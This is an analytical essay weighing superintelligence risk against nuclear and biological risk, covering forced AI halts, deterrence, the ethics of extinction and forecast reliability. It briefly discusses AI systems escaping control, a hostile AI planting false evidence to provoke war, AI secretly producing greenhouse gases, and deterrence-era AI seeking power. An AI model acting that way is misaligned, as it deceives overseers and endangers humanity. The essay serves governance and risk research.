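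### Nuclear explosives and asteroids

Baum first asks which asteroids would require a nuclear device. If space agencies also had the other, less controversial methods of deflection, they might need nuclear explosives only for the largest asteroids and those about to hit. Such collisions are very rare, though extremely destructive. A nuclear programme should get credit only for preventing these, since the other methods would deal with the rest anyway.

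The second step is to estimate the effect on war. A deflection programme could give governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons they would otherwise dismantle, and could affect whether they use them against each other. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because experts disagree about whether nuclear weapons save lives overall. The weapons make a major war deadlier but may also deter countries from starting one. For example, weapons that made major wars ten times as deadly would still save lives overall if they made such wars less than a tenth as likely.

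Baum examined these effects further in a 2021 paper. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs, summarises it in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. Using nuclear explosives in space could violate the Outer Space Treaty and weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. The conflict with disarmament would matter only once the world had far fewer weapons than it has now, because current arsenals contain more than enough for use against asteroids.

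An asteroid impact could also start a war if a government mistook it for an attack and retaliated. Baum lists seven past events that could have caused this mistake. In one of them, in 2018, an object released 173 kilotons of energy above the Bering Sea, and the US military assessed the explosion as a possible nuclear event. Astronomers could make such mistakes less likely by warning governments about incoming objects. Better detection would therefore lower the risks from both asteroids and war, so only the explosives require a trade-off between the two.

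The last step is to subtract one effect from the other. Researchers can estimate asteroid risk better than most global risks, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much a deflection programme would change the risk of war. Baum therefore reached no firm conclusion. In GCRI's summary of the 2019 paper, he judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk, but says he has low confidence in this judgement and that later work might lead to a different answer.

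By Ord's estimates, raising the nuclear risk by a thousandth, from 0.1% to 0.1001%, would cancel the programme's benefit even if nuclear explosives eliminated the whole asteroid risk of 1 in 1,000,000 per century. With Grilo's far lower estimate of extinction from nuclear war, the programme could multiply the nuclear risk by about 1,700 before it did more harm than good. Their disagreement hardly affected the trade-off between nuclear and superintelligence risk, but it could determine whether this programme does more good than harm. Neither estimate includes wars from which humanity recovers, and counting them would make the programme look worse.

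### Proposals to stop superintelligence by force

Some people would accept a higher risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from superintelligence, rather than accept more risk from superintelligence to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large AI training runs and the computer clusters that carry them out. He wanted governments to agree to track every advanced chip sold and to cap the computing power that anyone, including a military, could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed members to say openly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

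Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, gives one interpretation of Yudkowsky's position, and other readers thought he wanted countries to threaten nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He would accept the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The correction is fair, but it doesn't change the calculation much, because a nuclear war that begins as retaliation can kill just as many people.

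Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since drafted a detailed agreement. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many. Runs of between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth about half a million dollars, outside a monitored facility.

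The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because without that restriction, monitoring only the large data centres would stop working fairly soon. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored training run of $10^{22}$ calculations could achieve what now takes $10^{24}$.

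Members would first put diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions on a country working towards superintelligence. If that failed, they could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions to stop countries from breaking arms-control agreements.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence instead of a general halt. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain decisive superiority through AI. They want governments to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. The ladder would run from espionage and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres, though they think physical strikes would probably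 be unnecessary. They also favour inspections and joint off-switches that would let several countries stop a dangerous project together.

Baum's first step, applied to AI, is to ask which projects would still have to be stopped by force once safer methods were available. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to be able to bring in nearly all other countries through sanctions, political influence and access to chips. A weaker country that refused might have to be stopped by force, but would be unlikely to start a global nuclear war over it. The danger is much greater if the United States or China refuses, because the coalition would then have to threaten a nuclear-armed country that was also one of the two leading developers of AI. Force could therefore be needed in the most important case, whereas asteroid defence needs nuclear explosives only in rare cases.

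### When the reverse trade would reduce harm

Let $\Delta S$ be the number of percentage points by which a policy lowers the probability of a superintelligence catastrophe, and $\Delta N$ the number by which it raises the probability of a nuclear one. With the severity weights from the first section, the policy reduces total harm if

$$w_S\,\Delta S > w_N\,\Delta N$$

For example, an enforced halt might raise nuclear risk by half. It would halve superintelligence risk if it worked well, but lower it by only a tenth if it worked badly, perhaps because countries doubted the threat behind it. These effects are invented, but the starting risks in the table are published estimates for the century. The comparison gives Ord's figures equal weight because they are all for existential catastrophes. For the tournament superforecasters' figures, it counts extinction as 100 times as bad as a catastrophe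 with survivors.

| Starting risks | Superintelligence risk | Harm avoided | Harm added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Falls by half | 5 | 0.05 | gains 4.95 |
| Ord | Falls by a tenth | 1 | 0.05 | gains 0.95 |
| Superforecasters | Falls by half | 19.9 | 5.7 | gains 14.2 |
| Superforecasters | Falls by a tenth | 4.0 | 5.7 | loses 1.7 |

The halt is worthwhile on Ord's figures even if it works badly, because he gives AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and nuclear war a 0.1% chance. A halt that halved the AI risk would be a net gain unless it raised the nuclear risk above 5.1%.

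The superforecasters' figures are less favourable to a halt. A halt that worked well would be worthwhile if extinction were at least about seven times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors, which many people would accept. But if the halt worked badly, extinction would have to be well over a thousand times as bad, because the halt would lower the chance of extinction by AI by 0.038 percentage points and raise the chance of extinction by nuclear war by 0.037. These effects would almost cancel out, and the main result would be a higher risk of nuclear wars that most people survive.

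The result based on Ord's figures is also weaker because the figures leave out those wars. If we count only deaths among people now alive, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a war that killed half of humanity would cancel the benefit of halving the AI risk that Ord estimates.

Yudkowsky would accept so much nuclear risk because he regards doom from superintelligence as almost certain. If the risk of doom is 95% and a halt would cut it in half, the halt would lower it by 47.5 percentage points. Judged by expected deaths, the halt would then be worth even a certain nuclear war, provided the war killed less than 47.5% of humanity. This conclusion doesn't follow for people who think the risk from superintelligence is much lower.

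Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction would be enough to justify their agreement. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong argument for spending a great deal of money but a weaker one for risking a war, because reactor precautions mostly cost money and don't normally give one nuclear-armed state a reason to attack another.

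### How an AI race and a war affect each other

The size of $\Delta N$ depends on what would happen without the policy. If countries would otherwise race to build superintelligence, nuclear risk may rise anyway. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country in such a race faces three risks: it could lose the race, it could start a war, or everyone could lose control of AI.

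They describe several ways a race could lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country falling behind might let a machine decide whether to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system already automated part of that decision. An AI system could also miss something a human would notice, or an enemy could manipulate it.

Governments would find it hard to tell who was ahead, because they can't count AI abilities as they count missiles. Two countries might therefore both expect to win a war. One might also fear that its rival would soon be able to track its submarines or shoot down all its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing this. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might strike first in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

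Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already come into conflict over it. A government might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. For example, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking China or the United States would be extremely dangerous. But American leaders accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they might do so again if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

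Enforcing limits could lower both nuclear and superintelligence risk if the alternative is a race. Suppose a race would raise the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear catastrophe from 4% to 7%, and an enforced halt would raise it to 6%. The halt would then lower nuclear risk by one percentage point compared with the race. Compared with a world without a race, in which the risk stays at 4%, the same halt would add two points. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the same comparison for deterrence, arguing that it raises the risk of escalation but that a race does too.

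People disagree about which alternative is realistic. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think the claim that there is a race comes mostly from Americans, some of them in companies that would benefit from it, and could provoke such a race. A threat to bomb data centres could also provoke one, by persuading the threatened government that AI was worth fighting over. It would then be wrong to credit the threat with preventing a race.

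A race could also raise the risk from superintelligence directly. It leaves less time for safety research and gives developers a reason to skip it, while secrecy makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. A policy that ended a race might therefore reduce superintelligence risk considerably, even if AI research continued.

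A halt could also prevent some benefits for peace. Rendall and colleagues say advanced AI might help countries monitor arms-control agreements and avoid miscalculations. If safe advanced AI would have halved nuclear risk from the superforecasters' 4% to 2%, a halt that raised the risk to 6% would leave it four percentage points higher than it would have been with that AI, compared with two points higher than today.

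War could in turn change the risk from superintelligence. Fighting that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories could delay AI for years. But a government that survived the war might pour money into military AI and ignore its dangers, and broken relations between countries would make any later agreement harder. Suppose the policy raises the chance of war by two percentage points, and a war would raise superintelligence risk by ten points, for example from 10% to 20%. The added superintelligence risk is

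$$0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$$

percentage points. This is small compared with the five points saved by halving Ord's AI risk, but it is a fifth of what a halt would save if it worked badly. If war would instead lower the risk by ten points, it would reduce superintelligence risk by the same small amount.

### Whether threats would work

A threat makes people safer only if it changes what other countries do. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), successful deterrence requires a clear limit that governments can monitor, such as a ban on training a system with a certain level of hacking ability. The country making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the threatened country must believe this and care enough about the consequences to stop. It is unclear whether all of these conditions would hold for AI. Destroying data centres would be a dramatic step for countries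 at peace, and even sabotage has mostly happened during wars.

Critics of Yudkowsky's article made a similar argument. If China threatened to bomb the United States' AI laboratories unless it closed them within six months, American leaders would probably assume China was bluffing. They would also fear that giving in would invite more demands. They might then hide their data centres and speed up AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons. China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and in the meantime the danger from AI would have grown.

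Yudkowsky replies that a coalition convinced that a data centre might kill everyone would have good reason to destroy it, even if the owner were certain to retaliate. He says the members should announce their intention well in advance, because he thinks uncertainty about what would provoke a war helped to start both world wars. This is a good answer to the charge of bluffing if the coalition really believes in the danger and the other country knows it. He also cites Israel's 1981 attack on the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attack is weak evidence about what would happen between nuclear powers.

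Leaders are most likely to believe such a threat and give in to it if they also fear superintelligence, but then the threat is less necessary. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that once leaders understood how dangerous a race would be, the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty without military threats. Critics of Yudkowsky likewise point out that governments that took the danger seriously could spend vast sums on safety research and sanction countries that refused to cooperate.

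The bad row of the table is more plausible than it may look, because the same disbelief in the threat that keeps the fall in superintelligence risk small also makes a violent confrontation more likely. It would be a mistake to credit a policy with both the benefits of a threat that everyone believes and the low war risk of a threat that nobody has to carry out, unless the policy could achieve both.

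Threats also fail if obeying them brings no safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the economist Thomas Schelling's point that deterrence requires credible restraint as well as a credible threat. To stop its AI programme, a country would need to believe that its rivals would not attack or overtake it anyway. One speculative solution is for a leading country to set up some of its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure to degrade automatically if there were credible evidence that it had broken its promises. But an adversary might fake the evidence, and the country might secretly build new AI systems without the mechanism.

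Verification is therefore important for keeping the peace as well as enforcing the halt. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because the most advanced AI currently requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies could trace existing chips, and inspectors could monitor how owners use them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each make their own checks, so neither would have to trust the other.

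Even accurate checks could produce many false alarms. Suppose one large data centre in a hundred is secretly working on superintelligence, and inspectors always detect it but wrongly accuse 5% of the others. They would accuse about six data centres in every hundred, and about five of those would be innocent. No government should bomb a site on evidence this poor. More inspections could reduce the errors, but a country might refuse them to hide a superintelligence project or ordinary military secrets. Critics of Yudkowsky add that a hostile AI system could plant false evidence to make humans start a war. This resembles Baum's worry that a government might mistake an asteroid for an attack, except that the AI would cause the mistake deliberately.

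Enforcement also becomes harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Restricting research could delay this, but Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might still fail. Leaders could then have to either risk a secret project succeeding or take the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to be temporary, though the delay could still give researchers more time to make AI safe. They also warn that under deterrence, each country would want AI systems that strongly favour it and keep watch on its rivals, and that such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves.

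It matters that these policies are temporary, because each year of armed confrontation adds to the danger of war, while the benefit depends on what safety researchers do with the time. If enforcement adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war every year, it adds roughly two points over a decade. If superintelligence risk fell by one percentage point per year, as McAleese guesses, it would fall by ten points over the same period, which would be a very good trade. If safety research achieved nothing and people then built superintelligence anyway, the only benefit of the added war risk would be a ten-year delay.

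Safer measures should come first, as they do in Baum's analysis. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Countries could likewise share methods for controlling AI without first agreeing to stop developing it or to accept inspections.

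If shared research, chip tracking and sanctions could lower superintelligence risk from 10% to 7%, and adding military threats would lower it to 5%, the threats would account for two percentage points of the reduction rather than all five. They might still be worthwhile, because if extinction is ten times as bad as a nuclear war, a two-point reduction would justify up to 20 additional points of war risk. But if the threats made China or the United States refuse to share research, some of the other three-point reduction would be lost.

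## Whether the losses and the probabilities fit one scale

By the superforecasters' figures, accepting more superintelligence risk to reduce nuclear and biological risk is worthwhile if we count extinction as barely worse than a catastrophe with survivors, but not if we count it as a hundred times worse. To get an answer from those figures, we have to justify the weight we give to extinction. We also have to decide whether anyone knows enough about superintelligence for a forecast of its risk to be comparable to a forecast of nuclear war.

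### How much worse extinction is

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. Civilization is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so those survivors could have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

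Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would prevent most of it. The second group cares little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to come in future centuries. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* mentions a third group, who want to conserve humanity because it is valuable, as someone might want to conserve an old forest without wanting more forests.

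Unlike Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) put a number on this, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*. He assumed a constant population, lifespans of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which is typical for a successful species. Under these assumptions, about 500 trillion people are yet to come, and extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

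We can generalise his calculation. If a survivable catastrophe kills a share $m$ of humanity, and humanity would otherwise last $T$ years with lives of $L$ years, the severity weight of extinction is

$$w = \frac{1 + T/L}{m}$$

With Sagan's figures, $T/L$ is 100,000. The weight is then about a million if the survivable catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, and about 100,000 if it kills 99%, as in Parfit's example of a nuclear war.

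These weights assume that the survivors always recover. If there is instead a probability $q$ that they never do, and the future is lost anyway, the weight for a long future is about $1/q$, however many people might have lived. A one-in-a-thousand chance of never recovering reduces Sagan's million to about 1,000. So a weight of 1,000 is reasonable to try for somebody who cares about all future people and is fairly confident that civilization would recover.

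If only people now alive count, $T/L$ drops out and the weight is $1/m$. Killing everyone is then 1.01 times as bad as killing 99%, and ten times as bad as killing 10%. One reason to leave out future people is that someone who is never born can't be wronged. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

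Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that coming into existence can be good for a person even if it isn't better for her than never existing. Possible people could therefore have some claim on us, though perhaps not the same claim as existing people. This would give their lives a weight between zero and that of existing people's lives, but it doesn't determine how much.

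Parfit had a different objection to counting only effects on particular people. A policy that causes a disaster in 300 years also changes who meets whom and which children they have. The disaster's victims would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, but it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that morality needs a principle about how many people live and how well, whoever they are. He admitted that he had not found one that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Reasoning that multiplies future lives, as Sagan's did, leads to that conclusion.

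Giving extinction a very large weight can also mean asking a lot of existing people. Roberts (2025) worries in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that if extinction is the worst possible outcome, it may be worse even than a future in which survival makes life much worse for many people.

Parfit was right about what most people think. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public versions of his comparison with 80% in place of 99%. In the first group, most ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but less than a quarter thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was the greater step. The result shows that many people don't share Parfit's view, but not whether they had considered the billion years in his argument.

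### The trade with a weight of 1 and a weight of 1,000

In the table, one unit of harm equals a one-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe with survivors. The last row compares Martin Hellman's estimate of the risk of large-scale nuclear war, about 54% by 2100, with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by AI. It assumes that any large-scale nuclear war would leave survivors, and it omits pandemics and lesser AI disasters.

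| Figures | Extinction counts the same as a catastrophe with survivors | Extinction counts 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | gains 0.27 | loses 337 |
| Tournament experts | loses 6.5 | loses 2,229 |
| Hellman on war, superforecasters on AI | gains 26.6 | loses 353 |

On the experts' figures, the weight can't change the answer, because the trade makes both extinction and survivable catastrophes more likely. On the superforecasters' figures, the answer changes at a weight of 1.8, so weights of ten, 1,000 and Sagan's million all give the same answer. The philosophical dispute matters most in the last row, where the answer changes at a weight of about 71. Someone who cares only about people now alive would accept that trade, while someone who shares Parfit's view would probably refuse it.

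One can sometimes decide without any weight. Jeff McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence and Soviet domination, proposed preferring a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely. His principle applies only if the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and nothing else outweighs the benefit. On the superforecasters' figures, refusing the trade lowers the chance of extinction by 0.34 percentage points and raises the chance of a survivable catastrophe by 0.61. Whether 0.61 is "significantly greater" than 0.34 is debatable. In the Hellman row, refusing lowers extinction risk by 0.38 points and raises war risk by 27 points, an increase so much greater than the decrease that McMahan's principle does not settle the choice.

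Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any loss on the other side becomes tolerable. The warning is fair for the Hellman row, where the large weight given to extinction makes a tiny risk of it outweigh a very likely war. It has less force against calculations that use Ord's figures, because existential catastrophes are on both sides and the weight cancels out.

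A government may have reasons to avoid the largest weights even if Parfit is right. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that one prominent argument from future generations goes too far, because it also implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They say democratic governments can't use that argument to guide policy, but they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

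### Money as the scale

Benefit-cost analysis assigns a money value to every effect of a policy, and the policy passes if the total is positive. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reviews attempts to apply this method to catastrophes. One, by Graham and colleagues, estimated the cost to Australia of pandemic risk at 4.45 billion US dollars and of nuclear war risk at 3.58 billion. Most such studies consider one danger at a time, but the 2025 paper models halving all human-caused catastrophic risks over the next century and estimates the benefit in years of human survival and in money.

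The paper also claims there may be a "magnitude gap" between the largest risk and the others. In its example, the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next is 1 in 10 billion, so cutting the largest by a tenth does far more good than halving all the rest. The gap in published estimates is much smaller. On Ord's figures, cutting AI risk by a tenth removes one percentage point, while halving nuclear and pandemic risk removes 1.7 points. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, the two reductions are about equally good.

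Expressing the trade in money requires a price for extinction. According to Rendall, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated it in 2004 at 600 trillion dollars, "very conservatively". At that price, the trade would save about 10 trillion dollars and lose 60 trillion on Ord's figures. The ratio is the same as in percentage points, so converting to money adds nothing as long as every outcome has the same price. The conversion becomes useful when the policy has other benefits, such as economic growth. But at Posner's price, a benefit of about 50 trillion dollars, less than half a year of world output, would justify adding more than eight percentage points to the risk of losing humanity's future.

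Few people would accept that bargain, and the price is certainly too low. It works out to about $75,000 for each person alive today, whereas American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Their figure would make the cost of extinction over 130 times as high, and neither estimate counts future people.

Even with a better price, money is a reasonable scale for small changes in risk but a poor one for the trade on Ord's figures, which would add eight percentage points to everybody's risk at once. Economists infer the value of preventing a death from what people pay for slightly safer cars or demand for slightly riskier jobs. But someone who accepts 1,000 dollars for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept ten million dollars to die for certain, because she couldn't spend it. Benefit-cost analysis is also usually justified on the grounds that the people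 who gain from a policy could compensate those who lose, and after extinction nobody could pay or receive the compensation.

Discounting can also reverse the result. Analysts usually count a future dollar for less than a present one, and the paper mentions rates of 3%, 5% and 8% a year as typical. If a superintelligence catastrophe came 30 years later than a nuclear or biological one, the earlier loss would count about four times as much at a 5% rate, and the trade would still fail on Ord's figures. At 8%, it would count ten times as much, and the trade would succeed. Analysts discount money mainly because people will probably be richer later and need it less, which is no reason to care less about their deaths. The paper's main model uses a rate of zero.

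### When neither option is better

Perhaps some losses have no common scale. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. In an example associated with Joseph Raz, a student can become a lawyer or a clarinettist and can't say that either career is better. If the careers were equally good, adding $1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. But the student may find that the extra money doesn't settle the matter, in which case the careers were not equal.

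Philosophers explain such cases differently. Raz thinks that neither career is better and that reason leaves the student free to choose. Ruth Chang thinks the careers are comparable, but that neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par", and Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par as artists. She points out that Mozart was clearly better than a terrible sculptor, so music and sculpture can be compared. John Broome thinks such cases may be vague. There may be no exact salary at which law becomes the better career, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

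Extinction by a virus and extinction by AI can be measured on one scale, because both kill the same eight billion people and prevent the same future. Someone who knew the true probabilities of extinction and counted nothing else could work out whether to make the trade, so her difficulty is ignorance. A student choosing between law and music has a different difficulty, because she can know everything about both and still be unable to rank them.

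Some comparisons would probably fail that test. Suppose a war would kill half of humanity and leave the survivors free, while an AI system would kill nobody but keep everyone under a permanent dictatorship. Even with a full description of both worlds, many people could not say which was worse. Reducing the war's death toll by 10,000 would make the war less bad but wouldn't help them decide.

This matters for Ord's figures, because he counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes. But the policies can be comparable even if some of their outcomes are not. If half of his 10% for AI consists of dystopias, and their weight can be anything from zero to the same as extinction, doubling AI risk adds between 5 and 10 points of harm. If nuclear and biological catastrophes mean extinction, halving them removes at most 1.7 points. The trade does more harm than good at every weight in the range,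 so nobody has to choose a weight. Incommensurability would prevent an answer only if the reasonable weights lay on both sides of the break-even. On the superforecasters' figures, the break-even is 1.8, so the reasonable weights would have to include some below that.

### Ranges of probability

The trade is therefore hard to assess mostly because we know so little, and a single percentage can hide how little we know. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* draws the usual distinction between risk, where we can estimate the odds from past cases, and uncertainty, where there are no past cases to count. Someone can say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If she knows only that a coin is badly bent, she might also say 50%, but it would be more honest to give an imprecise probability, which is a range such as 10% to 90%.

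For existential risks, we can build ranges from published estimates. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at about 0.4%, and Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Half the combined nuclear and biological risk is between about 0.04%, using the superforecasters' figures, and 1.7%, using Ord's. The ranges overlap only slightly, so the trade is beneficial only if the true superintelligence risk is near the bottom of its range and the nuclear and biological risk is near the top.

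| Source for AI risk | Source for nuclear and biological risk | Points saved | Points lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Superforecasters | 0.04 | 0.38 | loses 0.34 |
| Tournament experts | Tournament experts | 0.78 | 3 | loses 2.2 |
| Ord | Ord | 1.72 | 10 | loses 8.3 |
| Ord | Superforecasters | 0.04 | 10 | loses 10 |
| Superforecasters | Ord | 1.72 | 0.38 | gains 1.3 |

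The only gain comes from combining the superforecasters' view of AI with Ord's view of pandemics. Someone could hold both views, for example because she thinks superintelligence is far away but genetic engineering is not. But people who fear one danger tend to fear the others, so this combination is less likely than it looks from the two ranges alone.

### Choosing under a range

The simplest way to choose is to average over the range. If every combination of values in the two ranges is equally likely, the trade gains in about 6% of them and loses 4.3 points on average. We could instead spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that an AI risk between 0.4% and 1% is as likely as one between 4% and 10%. The trade then gains in about 9% of cases and loses 2.5 points on average. Either average would lead us to reject the trade, but each is again a precise number that depends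 on weights somebody had to invent.

A more cautious rule is to judge each policy by the worst estimate for it. Using the highest estimates, the three risks total 13.4% without the trade and 21.7% with it, so the trade fails under this rule too. But the result depends only on the highest estimates, however many forecasters disagree with them. If one more forecaster put nuclear and biological risk at 40%, the worst total would be 50% without the trade and 40% with it, and the trade would pass.

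The least demanding rule excludes a policy only if another is better on every estimate. If we allow only combinations of estimates that one person or group holds, as in the first three rows, the rule excludes the trade. If we allow any combination, it excludes neither option, because the trade is a gain in the last row. Including Fodor's estimate for AI, 0.0005%, would have the same effect, because it makes the trade a small gain even with the superforecasters' other figures. The result therefore depends on which estimates we consider credible enough to include.

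A rule that permits any choice that helps on some combination of estimates can also allow a plainly bad series of choices. Suppose a government adopts the trade and later reverses it, and the reversal itself adds 0.1 points of risk. The rule permits adopting the trade because that helps on some estimates, and permits reversing it because that helps on others. After both steps, the government is worse off on every estimate than if it had done nothing. It could avoid this by sticking to its first choice, but the rule as stated doesn't require that.

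The case also resembles the lawyer and the clarinettist in that the rule would still exclude neither option if the trade reduced risk by an extra 0.1 points. Here, though, better evidence could decide between the options. If researchers showed that superintelligence risk was at least 2%, even the most favourable combination in the table would be a loss.

### Objections to using numbers at all

Some critics think that even giving a range overstates what researchers know. Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can compare risks with "different quantities of evidence and degrees of plausibility". They object that AI often ranks above climate change, even though AI's route to extinction is mostly speculation and there is far more data on climate change. They suspect that speculative dangers rank highly partly because nobody can rule out the stories about them. They argue that expressing these guesses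 as numbers creates a false sense of certainty and makes personal values look objective.

This is a good objection to treating the rows of Ord's table as equally solid, but a weaker reason for leaving AI out. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers might use a plausibility threshold to keep fictional dangers from absorbing attention. But a threshold that excluded superintelligence would treat its risk as zero, so increasing that risk to reduce nuclear or biological risk would appear to have no downside. Cremer and Kemp would surely not want that, since they also ask why people who fear dangerous technologies so seldom propose stopping those technologies.

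Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a more detailed case against the probabilities. It argues that a forecaster could justify one in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing resembles losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to derive the figure from a tested theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In the forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph.

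A forecaster's good track record is almost no evidence of how well they estimate the probabilities of rare events. A thought experiment compares two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably with one standard scoring method, and around a trillion with another. This kind of error could change the result of the trade. If we raised the superforecasters' extinction figures for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens to 1% each, the trade would break exactly even instead of losing.

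The 2026 repost of Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* says that current estimates are no more rigorous than earlier ones. It objects to basing policy on forecasts of existential risk from AI, not to forecasting in general. It argues that experts express vague fears as percentages, which politicians then turn back into vague fears.

Estimates of AI risk differ partly because they answer different questions. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz cites forecasts of 30.5%, 2.1% and 0.38%, and concludes that "we are clueless". But the first is the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, while the other two are the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe and extinction by 2100. A survey from December 2024, reported in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust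 on AI Doom?*, is better evidence of real disagreement. It asked researchers to estimate the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter said 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. With Ord's break-even of 1.7%, at least a quarter of them would accept the trade and at least half would refuse it.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, criticises the focus on extinction. It says that a nuclear holocaust brought about by AI would be unthinkable even if many people survived, and that the debate has neglected such disasters. It also criticises a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but said an AI system might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The essay asks why an AI that could take over that much industry couldn't also build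 more warheads.

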